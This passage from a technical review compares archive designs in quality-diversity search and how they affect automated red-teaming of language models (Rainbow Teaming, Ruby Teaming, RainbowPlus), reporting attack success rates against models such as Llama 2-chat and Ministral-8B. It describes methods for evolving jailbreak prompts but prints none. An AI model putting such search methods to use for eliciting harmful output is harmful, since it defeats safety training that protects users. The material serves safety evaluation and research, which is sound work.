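
Flageat and Cully (2020) avoided repeated tests in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*. Each cell in their grid holds up to 50 solutions. The algorithm picks a non-empty cell at random, then picks a parent within it with probability proportional to fitness. It tests each offspring once and places it in the cell that the result indicates. If that cell is full, the offspring replaces a random occupant, even if the occupant is fitter.

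Although replacement is random, good solutions are still more likely to be chosen as parents. Solutions that entered a cell through measurement error also lose their places over time, because their offspring tend to land elsewhere, while the offspring of solutions that really belong in the cell tend to land there too. Over many generations, the cell fills with close relatives of a good, repeatable solution, so testing each of them amounts to testing nearly the same solution repeatedly.

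Flageat and Cully compared six set-ups on a test function, a simulated arm and a six-legged robot, adding noise to both fitness and descriptors. They tested each cell 50 times to find its true position and quality. More than 80% of plain MAP-Elites' elites were in the wrong cell, compared with about 20% for deep grids. Adaptive sampling without the rule for moving elites did even worse than plain MAP-Elites, because good solutions blocked cells where they did not belong. Deep grids also had the highest total quality, though by a smaller margin. The comparison was not entirely even, because the researchers tuned the mutation rate for deep grids and used a standard value for the others.

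A later benchmark in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) had a less one-sided result. It compared several methods on four robot tasks, with equal numbers of tests per generation. Deep grids did best on three. On the hardest, controlling a four-legged robot with a neural network, two methods that retested the whole archive every generation did best once they had enough tests.

Testing every new solution a fixed number of times did surprisingly badly. Flageat and Cully suggest that this rejects early solutions that work only occasionally but could lead to reliable ones. The same objection applies to requiring three successes from every new prompt. An attack that works one time in five is a poor elite, but it may lead to a more reliable one, so it may be better to admit it and test it again later.

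Deep grids would probably work less well for Rainbow Teaming than for robots. A deep grid relies on many offspring landing in their parent's cell, but Rainbow Teaming always aims them at a different cell. A cell would therefore fill with descendants of many different prompts, and their results would be weak evidence of how reliable any one of them was.

Retesting the archive seems more practical. Over a run of 2,000 iterations, retesting all 100 elites every 20 iterations would add 10,000 responses to the roughly 24,000 from new candidates. Averaging the results would require a score, which a pairwise judge does not provide. The search could instead compare several fresh responses from each prompt and count the wins, but three responses from each would make nine pairs, or 36 calls to the judge for a single decision.

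## What is lost when each cell keeps one prompt

Even with a perfect judge, a single-elite archive would throw away useful prompts, because a prompt that scores below its cell's elite can still be worth reading, training on or mutating again. Dang and colleagues gave this as their reason for letting RainbowPlus keep several prompts per cell. They say that under the single-elite rule, the search converges too early on a local optimum within each cell, explores little of the variety within a category, and loses information when a better prompt overwrites one that could have contributed to later evolution.

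These flaws overlap, since a search that loses useful ancestors also tends to converge early and find less variety. It is therefore easier to ask what a deleted prompt could have been used for than to treat them separately.

### Output, parents and alternatives

The most obvious use for the discarded prompts is as part of the result. A single-elite archive keeps at most one prompt per cell, even if the search found thousands that worked. The discarded prompts need not be near-copies of the elites. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a single-elite search for edits that fool process reward models, which score the steps of another model's reasoning. The paper warns that two edits in the same cell of its 5 × 5 grid may differ substantially in meaning.

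A deleted prompt could also have been a parent, and nobody will see the prompts it would have led to.

Finally, a discarded prompt could have been used to test the target again after the developer patches it. Suppose two quite different attacks work in one cell and the archive keeps the stronger. The developer trains the model to refuse that attack, runs the archive again and sees a refusal. The other attack may still work, depending on how well the training generalises, but the archive no longer contains it. Samvelyan and colleagues report that fine-tuning on their prompts also made models more resistant to later rounds of the search, so training on one prompt per cell can protect a model against other prompts too.

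Logging every prompt, response and score to a file remedies two of these losses, and the file takes up little space even for the 32,000 candidates of a Rainbow Teaming run. The developer can later pick out all the successful prompts and rerun them on the patched model. The log doesn't solve the problem of missing parents, because the search draws parents only from the archive. If the search also drew parents from the log, the log would become an archive with unlimited places.

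### An overwritten parent

Overwriting a prompt can remove the parent needed to produce a much better one. In a toy case, prompt A holds a cell with a fitness of 0.70. After 200 iterations, the search finds prompt B, which scores 0.72 and overwrites A. One kind of mutation would have turned A into a prompt scoring 0.95, but no mutation of B can produce one.

Suppose all 100 cells are full, each iteration picks one cell uniformly and makes one offspring, and each offspring of A has a 2% chance of being the 0.95 prompt. The chance of success in each iteration is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. Over A's 200 iterations, it is 1 − 0.9998²⁰⁰, or about 4%. About 96% of the time, the search loses its only route to the better prompt before finding it.

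Now suppose every cell keeps two prompts, and the search picks a cell and then one of its two prompts at random. A's chance of producing the 0.95 prompt halves to 0.0001 per iteration. But if A stays in the archive for 10,000 iterations, its chance of producing that prompt at least once is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Every other prompt pays for this, because the search picks each of them half as often too. The cost grows with the number of places:

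| Prompts per cell | A's chance per iteration | A's chance over 10,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 1, if nothing overwrites A | 0.0002 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 63% |
| 10 | 0.00002 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.000002 | 2% |

With 100 prompts per cell, A does worse in 10,000 iterations than it did in 200 iterations alone. An archive that keeps every prompt and picks parents uniformly can select a good parent so rarely that keeping it is little better than deleting it, as a single-elite archive would.

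The most important of the example's generous assumptions is that only A leads to the 0.95 prompt. If B is a slight rewording of A, the same useful mutation probably works on B too, and overwriting A loses little. The calculation also assumes that A's 2% chance never changes, that the larger archives are full from the start and never drop A, and that the search identifies the 0.95 prompt and stores it in a cell. Each iteration here makes one offspring, whereas each iteration of Rainbow Teaming makes a batch of 16 or 32, so 10,000 iterations here make fewer offspring than one Rainbow Teaming run.

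The problem is worse in real searches for two reasons. When the target has answered each prompt only once, a gap of 0.02 could easily be noise, so B may not be better than A. The order of arrival also matters, because if B had come first, the algorithm would have rejected A immediately and A could not have produced anything.

### One family in many cells

A single-elite archive can also converge across cells, because a successful family of solutions can spread from one cell to the next. In their retina study, Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four randomly chosen elites, and all four came from one starting network.

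Four elites are a small sample, but they suggest that one family filled much of the map. If that family had held half of the map and many small families had shared the rest, the chance of drawing all four elites from that family would have been about 6% (0.5⁴). Solutions with a shared ancestor can still differ, though, as living things do even though they probably all share one. The four networks ended up in different parts of the map.

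Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume*, measured likeness directly by comparing elites' genotypes, the parameters that define each solution, in two ways. Spread is the average distance from an elite to its nearest neighbour. Similarity rises as the average distance between all pairs of elites falls. When spread is low, high similarity indicates one tight cluster and low similarity indicates several.

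A robot arm with two joints illustrates the idea. The archive had a cell for each small area the arm's tip could reach, and an arm's fitness was highest when its two joint angles were equal. The first arms were random, and their angles varied widely. After 5,000 generations, the elites reached thousands of different places, but their joint angles lay in a small region around the line where the two are equal. Vassiliades and Mouret call such a region the elite hypervolume.

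The next three tasks were harder: a mathematical function with 100 parameters, an arm with 12 joints, and a six-legged robot with 36 parameters. Spread fell during the search in all three. Similarity rose for the function and the arm but not for the robot, whose elites seemed to form several clusters. So the claim that elites gather in one small region holds for two of the three tasks.

This convergence isn't necessarily a fault, because if the best arm for nearly every position has similar joint angles, a good search should end up with similar arms. But the two measures can't be used to tell whether a search has found the only good region or has missed others.

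Vassiliades and Mouret saw the shared traits as an opportunity. They designed a mutation, directional variation, that uses a second elite to decide which traits to change:

x′ = xᵢ + σ₁·N(0, I) + σ₂·(xⱼ − xᵢ)·N(0, 1)

Here xᵢ is the parent and xⱼ is another random elite. The first random term adds a little noise to every parameter, and the second moves the offspring along the line between the two elites. In the paper, σ₁ is 0.01 and σ₂ is 0.2. If the elites have values of 0.2 and 0.6 for a parameter, the second term typically changes it by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If both have 0.5, that term is zero and only the small noise remains. The mutation therefore tends to preserve parameter values that successful solutions share and to make larger changes where they differ.

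On the mathematical function, directional variation reached a higher level in 10,000 evaluations than ordinary mutation did in 100,000. It also improved faster on the arm. On the walking robot, where the elites were less alike, it filled 7,274 of 10,000 cells, compared with about 6,700 for ordinary mutation, without a clear gain in quality. The archive kept one elite per cell throughout, so these gains came entirely from better mutations.

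Prompts have no parameters to subtract, so the nearest equivalent would be a crossover that combines two stored prompts. In red-teaming, highly effective prompts can spread across many cells, as they did when Samvelyan and colleagues removed their similarity filter. Keeping a second prompt in each cell might not help with this, because it could be a copy of the same prompt.

### A threshold that rises slowly

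Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2022), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, changed the rule for entering a cell. Their algorithm, CMA-MAE, draws candidates from a cloud around a central point, ranks them, and moves and reshapes the cloud towards the highest-ranked ones. Its predecessor, CMA-ME, gave a high rank to candidates that greatly improved on their cell's elite, which tended to make the search leave good regions too soon. Suppose a candidate scores 99 in a cell whose elite scored 0.3. It improves on the elite by 98.7, so the cloud moves towards it. If the next candidate in that cell scores 100, it improves on the new elite by only 1, and the search moves elsewhere even though this candidate is the best so far.

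CMA-MAE compares candidates with a threshold instead of the elite. Each cell has its own threshold t, which starts at a minimum that the user chooses. A candidate with fitness f enters the cell if f is greater than t. It replaces the occupant, and the threshold rises:

t ← (1 − α)·t + α·f

The learning rate α sets how fast the threshold rises. At α = 1 the threshold jumps to f, which gives the usual single-elite rule. At α = 0 it never rises, so the search optimizes fitness alone, regardless of which cells are already filled. Fontaine and Nikolaidis describe five candidates in a row that all score 100 in the same cell. With α = 1 and a starting threshold of 0, their improvements are 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0. With α = 0.5 they are 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, so the search moves away from the cell gradually.

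This rule lets more solutions enter a cell but doesn't keep any of them there longer. In the toy case with α = 0.1, if B came first, it would raise the threshold only from 0 to 0.072, so A could still enter with 0.70. But A would then overwrite B, because the cell still has only one place. As *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022) points out, the archive no longer always holds the best solutions, so the program has to record them separately. If A came first, B would overwrite it just as before.

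Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared the algorithms on three mathematical benchmarks, a robot arm task, and a search for varied images of faces. The table gives QD-scores, which they divided by the number of cells. The second column is for MAP-Elites with directional variation.

| | MAP-Elites | With directional variation | CMA-ME | CMA-MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function with one peak | 41.6 | 49.1 | 36.5 | 64.9 |
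| Function with many local optima | 31.4 | 38.3 | 38.0 | 52.7 |
| Function with a plateau | 47.1 | 52.2 | 34.5 | 79.3 |
| Robot arm | 71.4 | 74.6 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
| Face images | 12.9 | 14.4 | 14.0 | 17.7 |

CMA-MAE was best on all five. The paper also varied only the learning rate, which is a cleaner test of the rule. On the function with one peak, the QD-score was 62.7, 64.9 and 60.4 for rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, but only 37.0 for a rate of 1 and 5.8 for a rate of 0. On the arm, a rate of 1 lowered the score much less, with 75.9 against 79.0.

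These results are evidence against ranking candidates by improvement over a strict elite, but not against strict elites in general. Plain MAP-Elites has an equally strict archive, and it beat CMA-ME on the single-peak and plateau functions. It picks parents uniformly, so it doesn't leave a region just because an improvement there is small.

Rainbow Teaming's preference for weak cells works more like CMA-ME, because a single success can turn the search away from a cell. With the corrected formula, a jump in fitness from 0.2 to 0.9 divides a cell's weight by about 1,100. If the formula used a slow threshold with α = 0.1, the recorded value would rise only to 0.27 and the cell's weight would halve. The search would then look longer for other attacks in a cell after its first success. This design is untested, and it would leave fewer attempts for cells that have no working attack yet.

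A slowly rising threshold also helps when scores are saturated. On a plateau, where every solution scores the same, a strict archive accepts the first solution in each cell and then stops changing. In CMA-MAE the threshold rises a little with every visit, so the improvement over it is smaller in cells that the search has visited often. Fontaine and Nikolaidis prove that on a completely flat objective this steers the search towards the cells it has visited least. A safety classifier that gives 1.0 to every clearly harmful response creates much the same plateau.

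### Keeping a set of trade-offs

In *Multi-Objective Quality Diversity Optimization*, Pierrot, Richard and colleagues (2022) allow several solutions per cell. Their algorithm, multi-objective MAP-Elites, gives every solution two or more scores. Each cell holds a Pareto front, a set of solutions in which none is better than another on every score.

When an offspring arrives, the algorithm discards it if any occupant of its cell dominates it. Otherwise the algorithm adds the offspring and removes every occupant the offspring dominates. To choose a parent, the algorithm picks a filled cell and then a solution from that cell's front, both uniformly at random. Each front has a maximum size, and once it is full, newcomers replace random occupants.

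Suppose each prompt has two scores, the harmfulness of the response and the share of attempts that succeed. Prompt A scores 0.70 and 0.90, while prompt B scores 0.72 and 0.40. Neither dominates the other, so the cell keeps both. A prompt with 0.60 and 0.50 would not be added, because A is better on both scores. A prompt with 0.75 and 0.95 would replace both A and B. *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Molecules with Enhanced Nonlinear Optical Properties* (2026) gives a similar example from chemistry, in which a molecule with the better optical ratio and another with the better energy share a cell.

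Pierrot and colleagues measure the quality of a front by its hypervolume, which with two scores is the area that the front covers above a fixed reference point. With the reference point at zero, A covers 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63, and B adds only 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008. A single-elite archive that ranked prompts only by harmfulness would keep B and lose A.

They tested the algorithm on two versions of a mathematical function and on three simulated robots that had to run fast with little effort. Each run had a million evaluations. To keep storage equal, they gave their algorithm 128 cells with up to 50 solutions each and plain MAP-Elites 6,400 cells with one each. Plain MAP-Elites maximised the sum of the two objectives. To score it on the same terms, they entered every solution it produced into a second archive with 128 fronts, which did not affect its search.

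Multi-objective MAP-Elites had a higher total hypervolume across cells than plain MAP-Elites and two standard multi-objective algorithms in every experiment (p < 0.003). Plain MAP-Elites still did very well on the robot tasks, especially at finding the highest sum of the two objectives. Pierrot and colleagues explain that one objective had a much larger range than the other in these tasks. On the two-legged walker, for example, speed ranged from 0 to 4,000 and the effort penalty only from 0 to −4, so combining them into a single score lost little. On the mathematical function, where both objectives had the same range, plain MAP-Elites did clearly worse.

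This comes closer than most studies to a fair test of keeping one elite per cell against keeping several, because total storage was equal. But the two algorithms also optimised different things, and the main measure was the quantity that multi-objective MAP-Elites is designed to optimise.

The rule protects a prompt only if it is best at something the designer measures. In the original toy case, A's one advantage is its future offspring, which no score measures. If B were slightly more harmful and slightly more reliable, it would dominate A, and A would disappear as before. With many scores, the rule protects too many prompts, because almost every candidate is best at some combination of them. Zhao and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Multi-Objective Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, note that a search can then collect small rewards in familiar cells instead of exploring new ones. Their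 algorithm gives each front a threshold that rises slowly, as in CMA-MAE. It beat all the alternatives in two of four tests and roughly matched multi-objective MAP-Elites in the other two.

### The case for one elite

One benefit of keeping a single elite per cell is that every parent is the best solution found so far in its cell. Storing more solutions per cell adds weaker parents, so the best ones are selected less often. Fontaine and Nikolaidis observed a similar effect when they made their grids finer. Plain MAP-Elites did worse, which they attributed to it having more elites to mutate. Their test added cells, not solutions within a cell, so the comparison is indirect.

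A map with one elite per cell is also easy to read. Mouret and Clune noticed a narrow strip of unusually fast designs on their map of soft robots, all one cube thick, that exploited a quirk of the simulator. They guess that ordinary searches might have needed hundreds or thousands of runs to reveal it. A developer could read 100 prompts in an afternoon and see which rows are weakest. But a program can store ten prompts per cell and display only the best, so readability doesn't justify deleting the others.

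One defence of keeping a single prompt per cell is that a deleted prompt may have descendants in other cells. In the nine-cell example, robot D had already produced the fastest robot in the run before another robot replaced it. Rainbow Teaming always assigns offspring to a different cell from their parent's, so any descendants of A that survive its deletion are likely to be elsewhere in the grid. In the toy case, A has an 87% chance of producing at least one offspring in its 200 iterations (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If one offspring in five is kept, the chance that A leaves a surviving child is about 33%. The chance is much higher early in a run, because any prompt can fill an empty cell. But the mutator rewrites each offspring's subject and style, which may remove the feature that made A useful.

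A single-elite archive can produce variety. *EliteReplay* (2026) compares solutions from a MAP-Elites archive with solutions from plain repeated sampling, using 72,000 attempts for each. Two solutions to the same question used different strategies 66.2% of the time in the archive and 45.5% of the time in the plain samples. This supports using a grid, but it does not show whether keeping a second solution in each cell would have raised the figure further.

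### What red-teaming experiments have tested

With one prompt per cell, the method can't output more prompts than there are cells, and no experiment is needed to show this. The two reduced versions of Rainbow Teaming did worse than the full method, which is direct evidence that parents from other cells matter. But both versions kept one prompt per cell, so they don't test the effect of keeping more.

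The claim that keeping a single elite causes premature convergence within a cell is an inference. Dang and colleagues report much higher success rates than Rainbow Teaming, but they changed the archive and the judging method together. Their variants with one prompt per cell don't isolate the effect of keeping a single elite either, because they choose that prompt only after a search that stored many. The claim that overwritten prompts would have led to better ones is also an inference, supported by toy cases like the one above and by robotics. Archives such as deep grids benefit from keeping several solutions per cell in noisy robot tasks, but the extra solutions there also help correct measurement errors.

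A narrow mutator could cause the same symptoms. If a language model keeps returning to a few framings, its prompts will look alike however many the archive can hold. Faldor, Flageat and colleagues (2023), in *MAP-Elites with Descriptor-Conditioned Gradients and Archive Distillation into a Single Policy*, describe an extreme version in robotics. Suppose the fitness rewards a robot for saving energy, and the cells record where it ends up. A mutation that always increases fitness makes every robot stand still, so the offspring all land in one cell, the archive discards them, and the search finds no stepping stones. When the researchers made the mutation aim for a chosen descriptor as well as higher fitness, the QD-score rose by an average of 82% over four walking tasks, even though the archive still kept one elite per cell.

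*Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation* describes a milder case. When the search could evolve only the small networks that generate patterns of sound, it found most of the final elites between about iterations 150,000 and 250,000. When it could also evolve the signal processing, it kept finding new elites throughout the second half of the run and ended with more distinct elites. Giving the search a richer way to build solutions delayed the stagnation that a critic might blame on the archive.

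Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, tested language models as mutators that wrote programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. One set-up used a single model, another ran four copies of one model side by side, and a third used four different models: GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. All three had about the same total number of model calls. For each group of four, the researchers merged the archives and kept the best program in each cell.

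| | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four copies of one model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

The caption of one graph contradicts the last column by giving the four copies the highest final QD-score. The coverage figures have no such conflict, and suggest that a mix of models can reach cells that one model misses, even with a single-elite archive. Core War is very different from red-teaming, and the study measured variety between cells rather than within them. Still, it shows that a lack of variety is not enough to show that the archive is at fault.

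With a log, a researcher could run a test in red-teaming itself that takes fairly little compute. After a run, they could take the prompts the search had overwritten, mutate them as often as the surviving elites, and count how many offspring of each group beat the current elite in their cell. If the overwritten prompts did about as well as the survivors and led to different attacks, the archive would have been discarding useful parents. If both groups produced much the same prompts, the mutator would more likely be the problem, and extra places in each cell would mostly fill with near-copies.

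## Archives that keep several prompts per cell or a record of past attempts

Ruby Teaming, RainbowPlus and T-MAP all keep information that Rainbow Teaming discards. Ruby Teaming keeps a short history for each cell, RainbowPlus lets a cell hold any number of prompts, and T-MAP learns from every attempt, whether or not the prompt is kept. Only RainbowPlus lets the extra prompts serve as parents for new ones, but it changes so much else that its results are little evidence of the archive's effect.

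### Ruby Teaming: a short memory for each cell

*Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) keeps one elite per cell but also stores each cell's last three successful mutations, the prompts that won a place there. With each of these prompts it stores a short critique, written by a language model, of how well the prompt elicited the intended category of harm.

As in Rainbow Teaming, the mutator rewrites a parent prompt to suit another cell, but when it applies the attack style, its input also includes the prompts and critiques in that cell's memory. If the new prompt beats the cell's elite, it replaces the elite, the critic writes a critique of the new prompt, and the oldest entry drops out of the memory.

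An overwritten prompt therefore remains in the memory for a while, but it can influence only candidates meant for its own cell and can't be a parent. In the toy case of prompts A and B, the mutator could still use A after B replaced it, but A could no longer produce offspring for other cells, and a few more replacements would erase it. The paper is inconsistent about how many replacements that would take. In its text, the winning prompt enters the memory, so the three entries are the current elite and its two predecessors, but in the caption of its diagram, the displaced prompt enters instead.

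Toh and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2-chat 7B, a model from 2023, using a grid of 110 cells. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model served as mutator, judge and critic. After 2,000 iterations, 81 of the 110 prompts (74%) drew a response that Llama Guard 2 judged unsafe in the prompt's own risk category. Their version of Rainbow Teaming levelled off at 54%.

Of the 22 extra successes, 13 came from two of the 11 risk categories. Successes rose from zero to seven out of ten for specialised advice, and from three to nine for privacy. The critiques may have produced much of this gain by keeping the mutator on the subject, since Llama Guard 2 does not count harm in another category as a success. Adding only Ferret's category filter to Rainbow Teaming produced twice as large a gain on the same target, as measured by the same classifier, and the filter needs no memory. Toh and colleagues did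 not test the critiques and the earlier prompts separately.

They measured diversity by how evenly the successful prompts were spread over the risk categories. If pᵢ is the share of all successful prompts that belong to category i, and S is the number of categories, the two measures are:

Shannon's evenness index = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_S ln p_S) / ln S

Simpson's diversity index = 1 − (p₁² + … + p_S²)

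Ruby Teaming scored 0.95 on Shannon's evenness index and 0.90 on Simpson's diversity index, against 0.89 and 0.87 for Rainbow Teaming. With 11 categories, Simpson's index cannot exceed 1 − 1/11, or about 0.91, so Ruby Teaming's successes were spread almost as evenly as possible. But neither index measures how much the prompts within a category differ. An archive with ten copies of one prompt in each category would get the top score on both. This limitation matters more than usual for Ruby Teaming, because a mutator that sees a cell's earlier prompts may imitate them, and the similarity filter compares a new prompt only with its parent.

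In Toh and colleagues' test of memory size, the attack success rate (ASR) after 1,000 iterations was 62% with two entries per cell, 65% with three and 49% with four. The 16-point drop from three entries to four is hard to explain. A small mutator may handle longer instructions poorly, or results may simply vary that much between runs, in which case the 20-point gain over Rainbow Teaming is less certain than it looks. The paper gives one figure for each size, with no spread across repeated runs.

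The memory adds little computation. It holds at most 330 prompts, lengthens the mutator's instructions and needs one call to the critic each time a prompt wins a cell. Toh and colleagues also got past the limit on output, with little extra computation, by asking GPT-4 for five variants of each of the 81 successful prompts. They got 271 in all, of which 61%, or about 165, worked. They did not measure how much the variants differed from the originals.

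Ruby Teaming records only successful prompts, so its mutator has no information about what the target refused. *AgenticRed* (2026), which evolves whole red-teaming programs instead of single prompts, also passes on failed prompts. In each generation, a language model writes several new programs, and only the best performers enter the archive. Each generation also inherits a growing set of prompts, both failed and successful, that earlier programs tried.

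### RainbowPlus: no limit on prompts per cell

Dang and colleagues removed the competition for a cell altogether. In RainbowPlus, a candidate enters its cell if it scores above a fixed threshold, whatever the cell already holds:

G[z] ← G[z] ∪ {x′ : f(x′) > η}

Here G[z] is the set of prompts in cell z, x′ is a new candidate, and f(x′) is the judge's probability that the target's response is unsafe. Suppose the threshold η is 0.6, as in the method, and a cell holds three prompts when five candidates arrive with scores of 0.95, 0.70, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.20. The first three candidates enter, and the cell then holds six prompts because prompts are never removed.

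In each iteration, the algorithm draws one cell uniformly from the grid and one parent uniformly from all the prompts in the archive, except in the first 100 iterations, when the parents are seed prompts from a public dataset. The mutator, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, writes 20 candidates for that cell. The algorithm filters out those too similar to the parent, collects the target's responses to the rest, and has a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 score them. No score depends on another candidate or on the cell's contents, so Llama Guard can score the whole batch in parallel.

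The main comparison ran for 1,000 iterations on four models from 2024. The larger, 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 counted the successes. These are the results for Ministral-8B with seeds from a dataset called Do-Not-Answer:

| | Prompts | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 100 | 54.36% |
| RainbowPlus, whole archive | about 10,400 | 87.39% |
| RainbowPlus, median prompt in each cell | up to 100 | 91.65% |
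| RainbowPlus, top prompt in each cell | up to 100 | 95.55% |

The abstract of Dang and colleagues' RainbowPlus paper reports 10,418 prompts and a success rate of 95.55%, but these figures describe different sets of prompts. The first is the size of the whole archive, averaged over six seed datasets. The second is the success rate of only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell, at most 100 prompts in total. The distinction makes little practical difference, because the whole archive's success rate of 87.39% still gives about 9,100 working prompts, compared with about 54 for Rainbow Teaming. A developer who wants many attacks for safety training would clearly prefer RainbowPlus's output, provided the attacks differ from one another.

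The other measurements, averaged over the six seed datasets, were:

| Target | Hours, Rainbow Teaming | Hours, RainbowPlus | Diversity, Rainbow Teaming | Diversity, RainbowPlus | Prompts, RainbowPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.81 | 10.75 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 8,100 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 1.21 | 8.40 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 7,165 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.82 | 4.80 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 6,370 |
| Ministral-8B | 2.45 | 6.64 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 10,418 |

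Diversity here is 1 minus self-BLEU, computed on single words, so higher is better. The scores for Rainbow Teaming's archive and RainbowPlus are nearly equal, but RainbowPlus's score covers only the top prompt from each cell. Dang and colleagues left out the rest because self-BLEU takes too long to compute on thousands of prompts. The extra prompts that the method is designed to keep therefore have no diversity score. Random samples of 100 prompts from the full archive would have been quick to score.

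RainbowPlus includes a two-dimensional map of the full archive, on which its prompts spread over a wider area than Rainbow Teaming's. But ten thousand points will nearly always spread wider than a hundred, even if both sets come from the same source.

### An unequal comparison

The baseline produced far fewer candidates than RainbowPlus. Rainbow Teaming, as Dang and colleagues define it, produces one candidate per iteration, so 1,000 iterations gave it 1,000 candidates, or ten per cell. RainbowPlus produced 20,000, or 200 per cell. The original Rainbow Teaming runs averaged at least 320 per cell.

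This difference alone could produce a large gap. If every candidate had a 10% chance of working, ten candidates would include at least one success 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and 200 would practically always include one. A search that kept only the best prompt in each cell would gain just as much from the larger budget.

Dang and colleagues also gave the two methods different judges. Rainbow Teaming used the target model itself, to save memory on a single graphics card, while RainbowPlus used a small version of the classifier that later counted the successes. They consider this fair because both methods then ran on the same hardware. But a safety-trained model may refuse to compare two harmful responses, or answer "no" whenever asked whether the new one is more harmful. In that case no prompt would replace another. This could help explain why Rainbow Teaming's ASR was only 2.84% on Gemma-2-9b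 with one set of seeds, where RainbowPlus's top prompts reached 89.04%.

A third difference may come from the missing minus sign in Samvelyan and colleagues' formula for choosing cells. Dang and colleagues repeat the error in their pseudocode for the baseline. If their program follows the pseudocode, the baseline largely ignored its weak cells. RainbowPlus chooses cells uniformly, so it would not have had this problem.

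RainbowPlus took longer to run on two of the four targets, but it evaluated up to 20 times as many candidates, so its time per candidate was probably lower on all four. Scoring candidates in batches is an improvement, but it doesn't require an archive with several elites per cell.

### What the ablations test

An ablation that changed only the archive could isolate its effect. Dang and colleagues argue that this makes no sense for RainbowPlus, because the archive and the scoring depend on each other. A large archive does need scores, because comparing its prompts in pairs would take a lot of computation. But scoring also works with one prompt per cell, as Ferret shows, so they needed to test RainbowPlus with its scoring unchanged and one prompt per cell.

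They varied the number of mutations and the threshold instead, in runs of 50 iterations against Llama 2-chat 7B. Each figure is an average of three runs:

| Mutations per iteration | Candidates | Prompts stored | Share stored | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 14 | 28% | 80.4% |
| 5 | 250 | 67 | 27% | 81.9% |
| 10 | 500 | 120 | 24% | 90.8% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 277 | 28% | 90.2% |
| 30 | 1,500 | 429 | 29% | 87.3% |

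The share of candidates that entered the archive hardly changed. RainbowPlus stored more prompts because it generated more candidates, roughly a quarter of which passed the threshold.

These runs were also too short to test the archive as a source of parents. In the pseudocode, each iteration uses one seed, and parents come from the archive only after the seeds run out. The main comparison had 100 seeds, and HarmBench, the dataset used for the ablations, has 400 entries. In either case, a run of 50 iterations would end before any stored prompt became a parent.

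The threshold has a similar effect on the numbers. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 lifted the ASR from 66% to 94%, but the archive shrank from 210 prompts to 102. Multiplying the two gives the number that worked:

| Threshold | Prompts stored | ASR | Working prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 210 | 66.2% | 139 |
| 0.4 | 159 | 81.3% | 129 |
| 0.6 | 133 | 89.0% | 118 |
| 0.8 | 102 | 93.9% | 96 |

So a higher threshold discarded working prompts along with the failures. A developer who can check the prompts afterwards would do better with a low threshold.

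Some work outside red-teaming uses cleaner tests. Donaghy and Rastogi kept the number of model calls equal in their Core War experiments. *EliteReplay* goes further and isolates the archive's effect by fine-tuning the same model on either its MAP-Elites archive or the plain samples. On the database-query benchmarks BIRD and Spider, the model trained on the archive solved 74.6% and 92.8% of the problems, respectively, in at least one of 128 attempts, which was 8 to 9 percentage points more than the model trained on the plain samples.

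For RainbowPlus, the equivalent test would run the search twice with the same seeds, mutator and judge, generating 20,000 candidates each time. Each cell would keep every prompt that scores above 0.6 in one run, and only its highest scorer in the other. If both runs also logged every successful prompt, their outputs could be compared directly, and any remaining difference would come from the choice of parents.

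### The quadratic cost

Dang and colleagues also claim that RainbowPlus reduces the computation needed for the search from Θ(M²N) to Θ(MN), where N is the number of cells and M the number of prompts added to each. The computation would then grow in proportion to M rather than to its square. In the main text they attribute the quadratic growth to "traditional approaches", but their proof concerns an algorithm they call Multi-Prompt Rainbow, which stores many prompts per cell and requires each new prompt to beat all of them in pairwise comparisons.

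If every cell starts with one prompt, the first addition to a cell takes one comparison, the second takes two, and so on. Adding M prompts to each of N cells therefore takes

N · (1 + 2 + … + M) = N · M(M + 1) / 2

comparisons. With 100 cells and 20 additions each, that makes 21,000, whereas RainbowPlus would score 2,000 candidates. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't apply to Rainbow Teaming, where a candidate faces a single elite. Rainbow Teaming would need 2,000 comparisons for the same 2,000 candidates. Its four calls per comparison multiply the cost by a constant and leave it linear.

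Even Multi-Prompt Rainbow doesn't need a quadratic number of comparisons. Each prompt enters a cell by beating all the earlier ones, so if the judge is consistent, a candidate that beats the newest prompt would beat the others too, and one comparison is enough. More comparisons are needed only if the judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### RainbowPlus on HarmBench

A second experiment compared RainbowPlus with nine other methods on HarmBench's 400 harmful requests. RainbowPlus ran one iteration for each request and wrote ten rewrites, and a request counted as a success if any rewrite drew an unsafe response. Its success rate averaged 81.1% over 12 models. The next-best method, AutoDAN-Turbo, in which an AI agent gradually discovers attack strategies for itself, averaged 77.2%.

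Nearly all of that lead comes from Llama 2-chat 7B, where RainbowPlus scored 79.0% and AutoDAN-Turbo 36.3%. Over the other 11 models, RainbowPlus averaged 81.3% and AutoDAN-Turbo 80.9%. RainbowPlus was also faster, taking 1.45 hours compared with 13.5 for AutoDAN-Turbo.

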